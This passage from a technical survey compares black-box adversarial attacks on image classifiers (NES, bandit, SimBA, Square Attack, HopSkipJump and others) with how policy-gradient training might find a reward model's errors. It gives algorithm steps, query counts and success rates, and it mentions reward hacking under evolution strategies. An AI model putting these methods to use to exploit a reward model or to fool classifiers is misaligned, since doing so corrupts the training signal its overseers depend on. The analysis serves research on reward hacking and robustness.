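For a single direction, *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) derives $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, about 20% lower than this approximation. The difference becomes negligible with a few dozen directions.

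Ilyas and colleagues list 50 samples per estimate. If these are used in pairs, they give 25 directions, and with $d=268{,}203$ the expected cosine between the estimate and the gradient is 0.0097. If the 50 refers to pairs, as it does in their pseudocode, the cosine is 0.014. Either way, the angle between the estimate and the gradient is within one degree of 90°.

If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, a cosine of 0.0097 means that only about 50.3% of the estimated signs are correct. Out of 268,203 colour values, about 134,900 move the right way and 133,300 the wrong way. To a first approximation, a step that follows these signs raises the target's score 1% as much as a white-box step of the same size.

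A better formula would not improve the gradient estimate much. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proves that when queries are far fewer than dimensions, the NES estimate is close to the least-squares estimate, which has the lowest possible variance if nothing is known about the gradient beforehand. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers need not make the estimated direction much worse. For a label-only attack, *QEBA* (2020) derives a cosine between the estimated and true gradients that is proportional to $\sqrt{B/m}$ for $B$ queries in $m$ dimensions, provided the picture lies on the boundary between two labels.

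### Why the attack succeeds all the same

The errors in different steps are unrelated, so they largely cancel, while the small correct component accumulates as long as the gradient doesn't change direction too quickly. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tracked the true gradient during NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive steps.

An attack of median length uses 11,550 queries, or 5,775 random directions. If the gradient stayed fixed, pooling them all would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.145 to the gradient. The real figure must be lower, because the gradient changes direction over hundreds of steps and clipping discards some of the accumulated movement, but it is still much higher than 0.0097.

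Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry also tested how accurate a direction has to be for an attack to work. They took the true gradient's signs for a random 20% of the colour values, chose the other signs at random, and changed every value by 0.05 in a single step. The classifier then mislabelled more than 60% of the pictures. Such a step has about a fifth of the effect of one with every sign correct, so it has about twenty times the effect of a step based on one NES estimate. The experiment shows that a direction not much better than the pooled one can be enough, but not that one NES estimate is. The attack was untargeted, which is easier, but the NES attack has the advantage of measuring the slope again after every step.

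The limit of 0.05 also allows large perturbations. One that uses the full limit has a Euclidean length of about 26, while the white-box attack in the ZOO experiments changed ImageNet labels with perturbations whose average length was 0.37. The NES attacker's perturbation can therefore be about 70 times as long as an efficient untargeted one. Targeted attacks need longer perturbations, so the true margin here is smaller.

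Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explain why this room matters. They prove that, if the boundary between labels is flat enough, the shortest successful perturbation built from only $m$ random directions is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one when all $d$ directions are allowed. They tested the formula on four networks, with $m$ as small as a hundredth of $d$, and it was accurate to within 10% on average.

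For 5,775 directions the factor is 6.8. A successful untargeted perturbation built from those directions would then have a length of around 2.5, a tenth of what the limit allows. This is only a rough guide, because taking signs moves the picture partly outside the space those directions span, and the attack may not find the shortest perturbation inside it. Still, it means that almost any few thousand directions contain a good enough combination, so the attacker doesn't have to find one special direction among 268,203.

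### What changes the number of queries

With too few queries, the small correct component does not have time to accumulate. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) attacked the network ResNet-50 with at most 10,000 queries. NES, with a population of one, succeeded in only 4.24% of targeted attacks. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which directions tend to succeed together, succeeded in 77.09% with a population of 25. Both searched a coarse grid of 3,072 values. Even the original NES attack would have failed on more than half its pictures with that cap, since it needed a median of 11,550 queries. In Qiu and colleagues' untargeted attacks, NES succeeded 89.83% of the time with a median of 19 queries, but they observe that random noise alone was often enough for those.

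Attacks fail less often and need fewer queries when they use knowledge of how gradients usually look. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry built an attack that starts each gradient estimate from the previous one and treats neighbouring pixels alike. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a limit of 0.05 per value and 10,000 queries, it failed on 4.6% of pictures, compared with 22.2% for NES. Its successful attacks averaged 1,117 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES.

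Another way to reduce the number of queries is more relevant to reward models, because an output that fools a reward model doesn't have to resemble any original. In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement of resemblance and used the NES estimator to change a plain grey image until Inception-v3 gave it the target label. They succeeded every time, with an average of 1,701 queries. They also searched for a small patch and tiled it across the image, which accounts for some of the reduction. Even so, finding an arbitrary input with an undeserved score probably takes fewer queries than an attack that must stay close to a picture.

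### Where the identity stops

In the NES attack every pixel value is its own adjustable weight, so the picture can move in any direction. An image generator's weights are shared across all its pixels and pictures. Let $A=\partial\bar y_\theta/\partial\theta$ describe how its mean output responds to its weights. For a small step of size $\eta$, the expected REINFORCE update moves that output by

$$\Delta\bar y\approx\eta\,AA^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r(x,y)}{\partial y}\right].$$

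NES has the identity matrix where a generator has $AA^{\top}$, which enlarges the movements that the network makes easily and shrinks those it makes with difficulty. If $AA^{\top}$ shrinks a direction to zero, further queries cannot move the output that way until the matrix changes. The formula doesn't determine which directions a trained generator suppresses, or whether the adversarial ones are among them.

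With text the identity fails altogether, because tokens are discrete, although REINFORCE still estimates correctly how to change the policy's weights.

The spread of the samples also differs. The attacker fixes $\sigma$, so the spread stays the same throughout the attack. A policy's spread depends on its weights, and training can narrow it until nearly all the samples for a prompt are alike. Their scores then barely differ, so the policy has little to learn from.

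A pixel limit and a KL penalty also measure distance from the start differently. If every colour value moves by the full 0.05, the picture still looks much the same. But with $\sigma=0.001$, the KL divergence between the first and last Gaussians is $d\times0.05^2/2\sigma^2$, or about 335 million. A KL penalty with a coefficient above roughly three billionths would outweigh a rise in the target's probability from 0 to 1. Wider noise would make the divergence much smaller. The success of the NES attack within a pixel limit therefore doesn't show that a policy could find similar errors under a KL penalty.

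Salimans and colleagues applied the same estimator to a policy's weights. They added noise to the weights, ran each noisy policy for a whole episode, and moved the weights towards the noise that had produced more reward. This is a useful third case because it optimises a whole policy, as reinforcement learning on tokens does, but uses no derivatives from the policy network.

| | Noise on pixels | Noise on a policy's weights | Sampling of tokens |
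|---|---|---|---|
| What is sampled | Pictures near the current one | Sets of weights near the current ones | Texts from the policy |
| What is differentiated | Log-density of the noise, with respect to the picture | Log-density of the noise, with respect to the weights | Log-probability of the text, with respect to the weights, through the network |
| What sets the variance | Number of colour values | Number of weights | Mainly the number of tokens |
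| What is optimised | One input | A whole policy | A whole policy |

In *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) analyse the difference between the last two columns. For $d$ weights, $p$ numbers per action and $H$ actions per episode, they prove that noise on the weights needs at most on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^3$ samples to bring the squared gradient down to $\epsilon$. Noise on the actions needs at most on the order of $p^2H^4/\epsilon^4$, regardless of the number of weights. In a test with a digit-recognising network of 21,840 weights, where the only feedback was whether each guess was right, REINFORCE learned faster than random search over the weights. On simulated robots with small linear policies, the search over weights did better once episodes became long.

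These bounds assume continuous actions, so they don't apply directly to tokens, but a similar pattern holds. Salimans and colleagues argue that the variance of policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in an episode. For each token, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logits has an average squared length of at most 1, whatever the vocabulary size. The total for a 500-token answer is therefore at most 500, compared with 268,203 for noise on a full Inception-v3 picture, measured in units of $\sigma$. The useful signal may also be smaller for text, so this comparison doesn't give the number of queries that policy gradient needs. It does show that text has no direct counterpart to the huge dimension of the pixel attack, even when the language model has billions of weights.

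The number of dimensions can overstate how hard a search is, even when the noise is added to the weights. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model with its inputs and weights duplicated. The search then has twice as many dimensions, but it is no harder once the noise and learning rate are rescaled. Their larger game-playing networks did slightly better than the smaller ones. The difficulty depends on how many independent things the search has to get right, which may be far fewer than the number of weights or pixels.

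The last row of the table has the largest effect on the query budget. The NES attacker uses a median of 11,550 queries on one picture. A policy that samples eight outputs per prompt would have to return to the same prompt more than 1,400 times to sample that many outputs. Fewer visits can be enough if one kind of error earns a high score on many prompts, because the policy's shared weights combine what it learns from all of them. This doesn't help the policy learn an error that is specific to one prompt.

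But an error that works across many conditions can be harder to find. In the 2017 version, Ilyas and colleagues looked for pictures that keep the target label under any rotation of up to 30 degrees. They succeeded on all ten pictures they tried, and the altered pictures kept the label under an average of 95.7% of random rotations. The attack needed an average of 3.78 million queries per picture, about 150 times as many as the ordinary attack, even though they allowed each colour value to change by twice as much.

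## Random search with structured guesses

NES samples its directions from the whole pixel space without favouring any. No other estimate does much better without prior knowledge, so an attack that needs far fewer queries has to use some knowledge of how classifiers respond to images. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found several regularities that an attacker can assume without seeing the target's weights. These reduced the median number of queries for an untargeted attack on Inception-v3 to 24, and some of the attacks that use them estimate no gradient at all.

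### Carrying an estimate forward

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry call such assumptions priors, and their attack uses two. The time prior is that successive gradients are similar, and the tile prior is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values. To check the tile prior, they averaged gradients over square tiles and found that the averaged gradients still pointed in much the same direction as the originals.

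They call the method a bandit attack, after problems in which a player repeatedly picks an action and learns only what that action cost. The action here is a guess at the gradient. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$, with one entry per colour for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels. For Inception-v3, that means about 7,500 entries instead of 268,203. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Move the picture a small step along $v$, and clip any change that exceeds the limit.
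2. Draw a random direction $u$ in the tiled space and form two rival guesses, $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$.
3. Nudge the picture along each rival in turn and query the classifier's loss $L$, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
4. Move $v$ towards the rival that raised the loss more.

In the simplest version, the last step is

$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon(v+\delta u))-L(x+\epsilon(v-\delta u))}{\delta\epsilon}\,u.$$

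For small nudges the fraction is close to $2\,\nabla L\cdot u$, so each round adds an NES estimate from a single pair of queries to a running total. The attack changes the image after every two queries, whereas NES, as tuned for the comparison, used 100 queries for each step.

Both priors helped the attack outperform NES. The time prior alone, which carries $v$ forward, accounted for about 60% of the drop in failures on Inception-v3, and adding tiles accounted for the rest. On the images where NES succeeded, the time prior alone cut the average number of queries by 30%, and the two priors together cut it by 59%, to 703.

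### Keeping any change that helps

An attacker can also skip the gradient estimate and keep whichever changes work. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker fixes a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length one, picks one at random and adds 0.2 times that direction to the picture. If the probability of the correct label falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the direction instead, and discards it if that fails too. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, the changes can't cancel, and after $T$ accepted changes the perturbation has length $0.2\sqrt{T}$.

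The simplest directions each change a single colour value. Low-frequency cosine waves, smooth patterns spread across the whole picture, work better on large images. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a wave lowered the correct label's probability for 98% of the waves, compared with 73% of the single values. Untargeted attacks took an average of 1,283 queries with waves and 1,665 with single values, and both succeeded on about 98% of pictures.

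In targeted attacks, the waves reduced the median number of queries from 7,038 to 4,854, but the success rate fell from 100% to 96.5%, apparently because some pictures have no adversarial version within reach that uses only smooth patterns. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the waves did not reduce the number of queries.

Guo and colleagues also tried SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, using 50 pictures rather than the single examples in the NES experiments. Within 5,000 queries per picture, SimBA removed the service's top three labels from about 70% of the pictures.

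SimBA takes small steps and can't undo a poor one. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by changing nearly every colour value by the full permitted amount from the start and searching only over the signs. It begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with random signs. At every iteration it places a square at a random position, chooses plus or minus for each colour, and applies that sign throughout the square. It then uses one query to check whether the correct label's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, and discards the change if it hasn't. On Inception-v3 the squares start 67 pixels wide and shrink to 4 by the end of a 10,000-query budget.

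The changes are square because of how convolutional networks process a picture. The first layer slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the picture, and a change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close to a square as possible fully covers the most windows. A 6 × 6 block covers 16 windows of 3 × 3 pixels, while a 3 × 12 strip covers only 10 and scattered pixels usually cover none.

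Experiments on ResNet-50 support this explanation. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per colour took 73. All three versions succeeded on every picture, so better guesses alone cut the average number of queries by a factor of more than five.

The same assumption makes the search miss some gradients. If the gradient's sign alternates from pixel to pixel like a checkerboard, its values cancel over any 2 × 2 square, so a search with such squares gets no guidance from it. The paper's convergence proof therefore covers only the slower version with independent signs.

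### How much the feedback adds

Structured guesses this good might work almost as well without the scores. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, give results that separate the effect of the guesses' structure from the effect of the scores. They divided the picture into a grid of 50 × 50 tiles and changed each tile's colour values by $0.05\tanh(\tau)$, which keeps every change within the limit for any $\tau$. Of the several methods they used to search over $\tau$, the most successful was again CMA-ES, which moves the centre of its sampling towards the best-scoring candidates and also learns which directions work together.

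CMA-ES succeeded in 99.2% of untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with an average of 630 queries. Random tiled patterns, drawn without using earlier scores, succeeded on 38% of pictures, and half of those successes came within about five queries. Structure alone was enough for that 38%, but the search needed feedback for most of the other pictures. On VGG-16, Square Attack had a median of one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the pictures.

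Low query counts in untargeted attacks therefore partly reflect how fragile these networks were. Targeted attacks are a better test of the search, because a random pattern is very unlikely to produce one chosen label out of 1,000. CMA-ES succeeded in every targeted attack, with an average of 6,662 queries.

### Success rates and query counts

The table compares the attacks under two limits. The first caps the change to each colour value at 0.05, and the second caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation at 5. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per picture. Targeted attacks could use up to 100,000 under the first limit and 60,000 under the second. The query counts include only successful attacks.

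| Goal | Network | Limit | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 0.05 per value | NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | – |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 0.05 per value | Bandit | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 0.05 per value | Tiled CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 0.05 per value | Square | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
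| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 0.05 per value | Bandit | 98.6% | 727 | 136 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 0.05 per value | Tiled CMA-ES | 100% | 270 | 143 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 0.05 per value | Square | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | Length 5 | Bandit | 90.2% | 1,486 | 660 |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | Length 5 | SimBA, waves | 64.5% | 651 | 564 |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | Length 5 | Square | 92.9% | 1,100 | 385 |
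| Targeted | Inception-v3 | 0.05 per value | Bandit | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| Targeted | Inception-v3 | 0.05 per value | Tiled CMA-ES | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Targeted | Inception-v3 | 0.05 per value | Square | 100% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| Targeted | Inception-v3 | Length 5 | Bandit | 75.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| Targeted | Inception-v3 | Length 5 | SimBA, waves | 74.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
| Targeted | Inception-v3 | Length 5 | Square | 66.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

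The bandit attack's untargeted results are better here than in its original paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in its code before rerunning it. SimBA's low untargeted average is misleading because SimBA failed on the harder pictures. On the pictures where all three length-limited attacks succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

With a limit of 0.05, Square Attack's median for targeted attacks was about a quarter of the 11,550 queries that NES needed. But when the limit was on total length, Square Attack failed on a third of the targeted attacks, more than either rival.

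### Why a small search is enough

The attacks need a small space, known in advance, that contains more of the gradient than its size would suggest. This is a weaker condition than the gradient having only a few important components. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry examined the gradients of 5,000 pictures and found them spread over many components, whether they used pixels, wavelets or principal components.

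Suppose the full space has $d$ dimensions and the small one has $k$. Let $c$ be the cosine between the true gradient and the closest direction in the small space. With $m$ random directions, where $m$ is much smaller than $k$, the estimate's cosine to the gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}\ \text{ in the full space and }\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}\ \text{ in the small one.}$$

The small space is better only if $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.17 for 7,500 tile values and 268,203 colour values. A randomly chosen space of 7,500 dimensions would also have a $c$ of about 0.17, so reducing the dimension achieves nothing by itself. Tiles help because real gradients are smooth enough to keep $c$ higher. If $c$ were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need about a ninth as many queries as in the full space for an equally accurate estimate.

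Attackers still rely on this regularity. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes several methods that search low-frequency patterns or local patches. *DP-TRAE* (2025) groups neighbouring pixels into blocks because changing them one at a time takes too many queries. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still calls SimBA a strong baseline.

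An attack that uses knowledge of the target's regularities therefore needs far fewer queries than the worst-case dimension bounds predict. This weakens the objection that policy gradient can't find a reward model's errors because outputs have too many dimensions. However, policy gradient samples its guesses from the policy, so its prior over outputs is the policy's own distribution, which may not reflect the reward model's regularities.

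### Effective dimension in language models

Smooth gradients might be peculiar to images. Zeroth-order training of language models is a harder test, because the search covers billions of weights and has no obvious equivalent of a tile. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 66 billion weights with MeZO. Each step uses the same paired estimate as the NES attack, with a single random vector that changes all the weights at once.

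Classical theory predicts that this should be slower than ordinary gradient descent by a factor of about $d$, the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues explain why it might not be. Let $g$ be the gradient, $z$ the random vector and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. A step of $-\eta\,(g\cdot z)\,z$ changes the loss on average by roughly

$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2+\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\|g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

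The first term is the progress and the second is the harm done by overshooting. Let $\ell$ be the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss curves that strongly in every direction, the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is $d\ell$, and steps have to be about $d$ times shorter than in gradient descent. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, the effective rank $r=\mathrm{tr}(H)/\ell$ is much smaller than $d$. The random step still moves mostly in the flat directions, but those movements barely change the loss, so the slowdown is about $r$ instead of $d$.

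On a model with 13 billion weights, MeZO used 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 used by ordinary fine-tuning. Its best variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. Training only a small subset of weights made little difference to the speed, as the explanation predicts. Malladi and colleagues also trained a smaller model directly on its accuracy, which has no useful gradient. That model reached 92.7% on a sentiment task, compared with 93.3% for MeZO with the usual loss, but only 68.6% on a question-classification task, compared with 94.3%.

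Nobody measured $r$ in these models, because the calculation would take too much compute. Malladi and colleagues infer from earlier work on other networks that it is small. *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) provides some indirect support. Its method, a closer counterpart to tiles, gives the gradient estimate the low-rank structure typical of true gradients. It beat MeZO in 10 of 12 comparisons on models of 30 and 66 billion weights, mostly by a point or two.

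More importantly, MeZO worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble the model's original training. The effective dimension may be small only for tasks the model can nearly do already, and finding a reward model's errors may not be one of them.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that the effect extends further. They trained all the weights of seven language models, the largest with 8 billion, using an evolution strategy with only 30 noisy copies of the model per update. For 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the NES formula gives a cosine of about 0.00007 between the estimated gradient and the true one. The task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target value, and the reward depended only on the finished answer.

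The evolution strategy beat both PPO and GRPO on all seven models. On a model with 3 billion weights, it reached 60.5% accuracy, while the better of PPO and GRPO reached 32.5%. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, so it did not need a model that could already do the task well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, which makes the comparison more convincing.

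They also report that an evolution strategy leads to less reward hacking than reinforcement learning when neither method has an added penalty. They attribute this to the evolution strategy raising the average reward of many noisy models, which is harder to exploit than the reward of one. If so, the search method affects which errors training finds in the reward model, as well as how fast it finds them.

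### Classifiers trained to resist attack

None of the networks in the table had adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs and teach the network to label them correctly. This training makes attacks much less successful, whether or not the attacker has the gradient.

Meunier and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way and allowed changes of up to 8/256 per colour value. A white-box attack of 20 gradient steps succeeded on 36% of pictures. With up to 20,000 queries each, the bandit attack reached 34.8%, tiled CMA-ES 40.2%, and another score-based method, the Parsimonious attack, 42%. CMA-ES did worse here with coarse tiles, succeeding on 30.4% of pictures with ten tiles along each side, compared with 40.2% when it used twenty or searched every pixel separately.

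Square Attack produced a similar result on MNIST. The best white-box attacks had reduced the accuracy of two adversarially trained networks to 88.13% and 93.33%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% and 92.58%, using 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries on each image. In these experiments, adversarial training protected the networks far more than withholding the gradient did. The figures date from 2019 and come from small images, so they are weak evidence about how white-box and black-box attacks compare on today's robust networks.

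Relying on the gradient can weaken an attack. Some defences cause gradient masking, where the gradient becomes uninformative although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. One defence averaged a network's outputs over points around the picture, and on ImageNet it appeared to keep 76.1% accuracy under a white-box attack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced that accuracy to 0.4%.

Some score-based attacks lack this advantage. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked one of the robust MNIST networks under a limit on the total length of the change to each image, a limit the network had not been trained for. A white-box attack with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy, and Square Attack left 16.7%. The bandit attack, which follows the local slope, left 80.1%, and SimBA left 87.6%. Square Attack probably did better because its changes are large enough to cross regions where the local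 slope is misleading. A language model's sampled answers also differ widely from one another, so policy gradient can still find a better-scoring answer when the slope around one answer is uninformative.

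## Boundary attacks: searching with labels and no scores

A score-based attacker can tell whether a change has helped even while the classifier still gives the right answer, but a decision-based attacker can't. Most decision-based attacks therefore start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, however little it resembles the original, and then make it more like the original. This works well on classifiers, but a policy that trains on rewards of 0 or 1 usually has no successful output to start from.

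### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective attack of this kind on ImageNet networks. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, redrawn until the classifier gives it a different label from the original image's. A targeted attack starts from any picture that already has the target label. To get a tiger cat classified as a dalmatian, for example, the attacker starts from a photograph of a dalmatian. The label "dalmatian" is correct at first and becomes wrong once the attack has made the picture look like a cat without changing the label.

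Each step has two parts:

1. Move the picture a short way in a random direction, adjusted so that its distance from the original stays the same.
2. If the label is still wrong, move the picture slightly towards the original and query again.

The attacker keeps a move only if the label stays wrong. Where the boundary between labels is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should pass this test. The attacker shortens the sideways moves if far fewer than half pass and lengthens them if about half or more pass. The moves towards the original shrink as the picture gets closer to it, and the attack ends when their length is close to zero.

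The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per colour value was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack and $0.75\times10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, also white-box. A squared change of $10^{-7}$ is less than a tenth of a brightness level. But the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and computed 37 gradients. Many of the Boundary Attack's queries refined a perturbation that was already invisible. In the dalmatian example, no trace of the dog remained after about 10,000 queries.

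The Boundary Attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that causes gradient masking. A simple gradient attack failed completely on these networks, but on MNIST the Boundary Attack's median squared change to the image rose only from 0.0036 without distillation to 0.0042 with it.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes information, because a rejected move also shows where the boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves as well as the accepted ones. Their attack repeats three steps:

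1. Search between the current picture and the original, halving the interval each time, until the picture is only just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query a batch of pictures around that point and estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the wrong region.
3. Move along the estimate, halving the move until the label is still wrong.

Let $\phi(z)$ be 1 if picture $z$ gets a label the attacker wants and $-1$ if it doesn't. With $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one and a small distance $\delta$, the estimate is

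$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

The estimate adds directions that lead into the wrong region and subtracts those that lead out of it, so every term points at least slightly into that region. The components along the boundary tend to cancel.

This works only near the boundary. In $d$ dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the normal, so a move of length $\delta$ typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about $\delta/\sqrt d$. If the picture is much further away than that, nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose it is a distance $h$ inside the wrong region and the boundary is flat. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright show that the share of directions that cross the boundary is at most

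$$\frac{2}{c}\,e^{-c^2/2},\qquad c=\frac{\sqrt{d-2}\;h}{\delta}.$$

Their ImageNet pictures have 150,528 colour values. If $h$ is one hundredth of $\delta$, $c$ is about 3.9 and fewer than 0.03% of directions cross the boundary. A batch of 100 would then usually return 100 identical answers, and $\hat g$ would be an average of random directions that contains almost no information about the boundary.

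The attack avoids this by searching very precisely. The search stops within $D/d^{1.5}$ of the boundary, where $D$ is the distance from the original before the search, and $\delta$ is $D/d$. This keeps $c$ at about 1 or less, so at least one direction in six crosses the boundary. The search needs only 26 halvings to reach this precision for a picture of this size.

Because the answers are rarely split evenly, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also subtract the batch's average answer $\bar\phi$:

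$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\phi(x+\delta u_b)-\bar\phi\right)u_b.$$

This is the same baseline that GRPO uses. When all the answers agree, every term is zero.

At the boundary, labels are almost as informative as scores. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker who knows only the sign of the slope along each of $B$ perpendicular directions can estimate the gradient with an average squared cosine to the true gradient of $\left(\tfrac{2}{\pi}(B-1)+1\right)/d$. For 100 directions and $d = 150{,}528$ colour values, the cosine is about 0.021. Exact slopes along the same directions would give 0.026, so using only signs lowers the cosine by about a fifth.

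### Distances reached

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median Euclidean length of the perturbation on ResNet classifiers.

| Pictures and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
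| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both keep a picture that the classifier mislabels throughout the search, and they succeed when that picture is close enough to the original. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of untargeted HopSkipJump attacks brought every colour value within 8 brightness levels of the original in 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same success rate. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump brought half the pictures within 16 levels in 1,000 queries.

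Targeted attacks on ImageNet were much harder. HopSkipJump matched white-box targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 within 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but did not match them on ImageNet within 25,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright think this is partly due to the starting image. An untargeted attack starts from the original image blended with just enough noise to change the label, while a targeted attack starts from an unrelated photograph and may converge to a poor part of the decision boundary.

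### The cost of losing the scores

When HopSkipJump limits the largest change to any colour value, its median untargeted perturbation on ImageNet is 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The median therefore falls to the usual limit of 0.05 between those two query counts, probably nearer 1,000. Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, needed a median of 11 queries on a ResNet-50, about a hundredth as many.

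For targeted attacks, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries. Attacks that use scores got within 0.05 on Inception-v3 after a median of 11,550 queries for NES and 2,859 for Square Attack. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 2.7 million queries.

These figures are from 2018 and 2019, and the gap has since narrowed. The strongest recent untargeted result is DPAttack, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. With a limit of 0.05, it fooled a ResNet-50 on all 200 ImageNet pictures tested within 3,000 queries. It needed a mean of 180 queries and a median of 39, compared with 73 and 11 for Square Attack. The two experiments used different pictures, but they suggest that an untargeted attack now needs only about three times as many queries when the scores are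 hidden.

Much of DPAttack's improvement comes from its starting direction. It builds its first perturbation from the original picture's mix of coarse and fine patterns, without any queries, because classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that are already strong in a picture. The label changes at a median distance of 0.069 per colour value along that direction, close to the limit, compared with 0.341 along a direction of random noise. The attack then flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer.

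In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues' rerun of HopSkipJump succeeded on only 23% of pictures within 3,000 queries. That is much worse than its original results imply, so DPAttack's lead over it is probably exaggerated. DPAttack's lead over its closest rival, ADBA, which succeeded on 99% of the pictures with a median of 100 queries, is more credible.

DPAttack is untargeted. For targeted attacks, Xu and colleagues treat the distance to the boundary as a function of direction and minimise it using momentum. Their best version without a substitute model searches smooth perturbations with 9,408 values. After 20,000 queries, its perturbations had a mean length of 7.38 on the ImageNet network Inception-v4 and 3.79 on a Swin Transformer, compared with 19.52 and 12.75 for HopSkipJump. The target was always the next label in ImageNet's list, which is often a similar object, so the task was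 probably easier than it would be with a random target.

All of these targeted attacks need an example of the target label. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack that uses only labels, explicitly assumes that the attacker has at least one picture that the classifier already assigns to the target label.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

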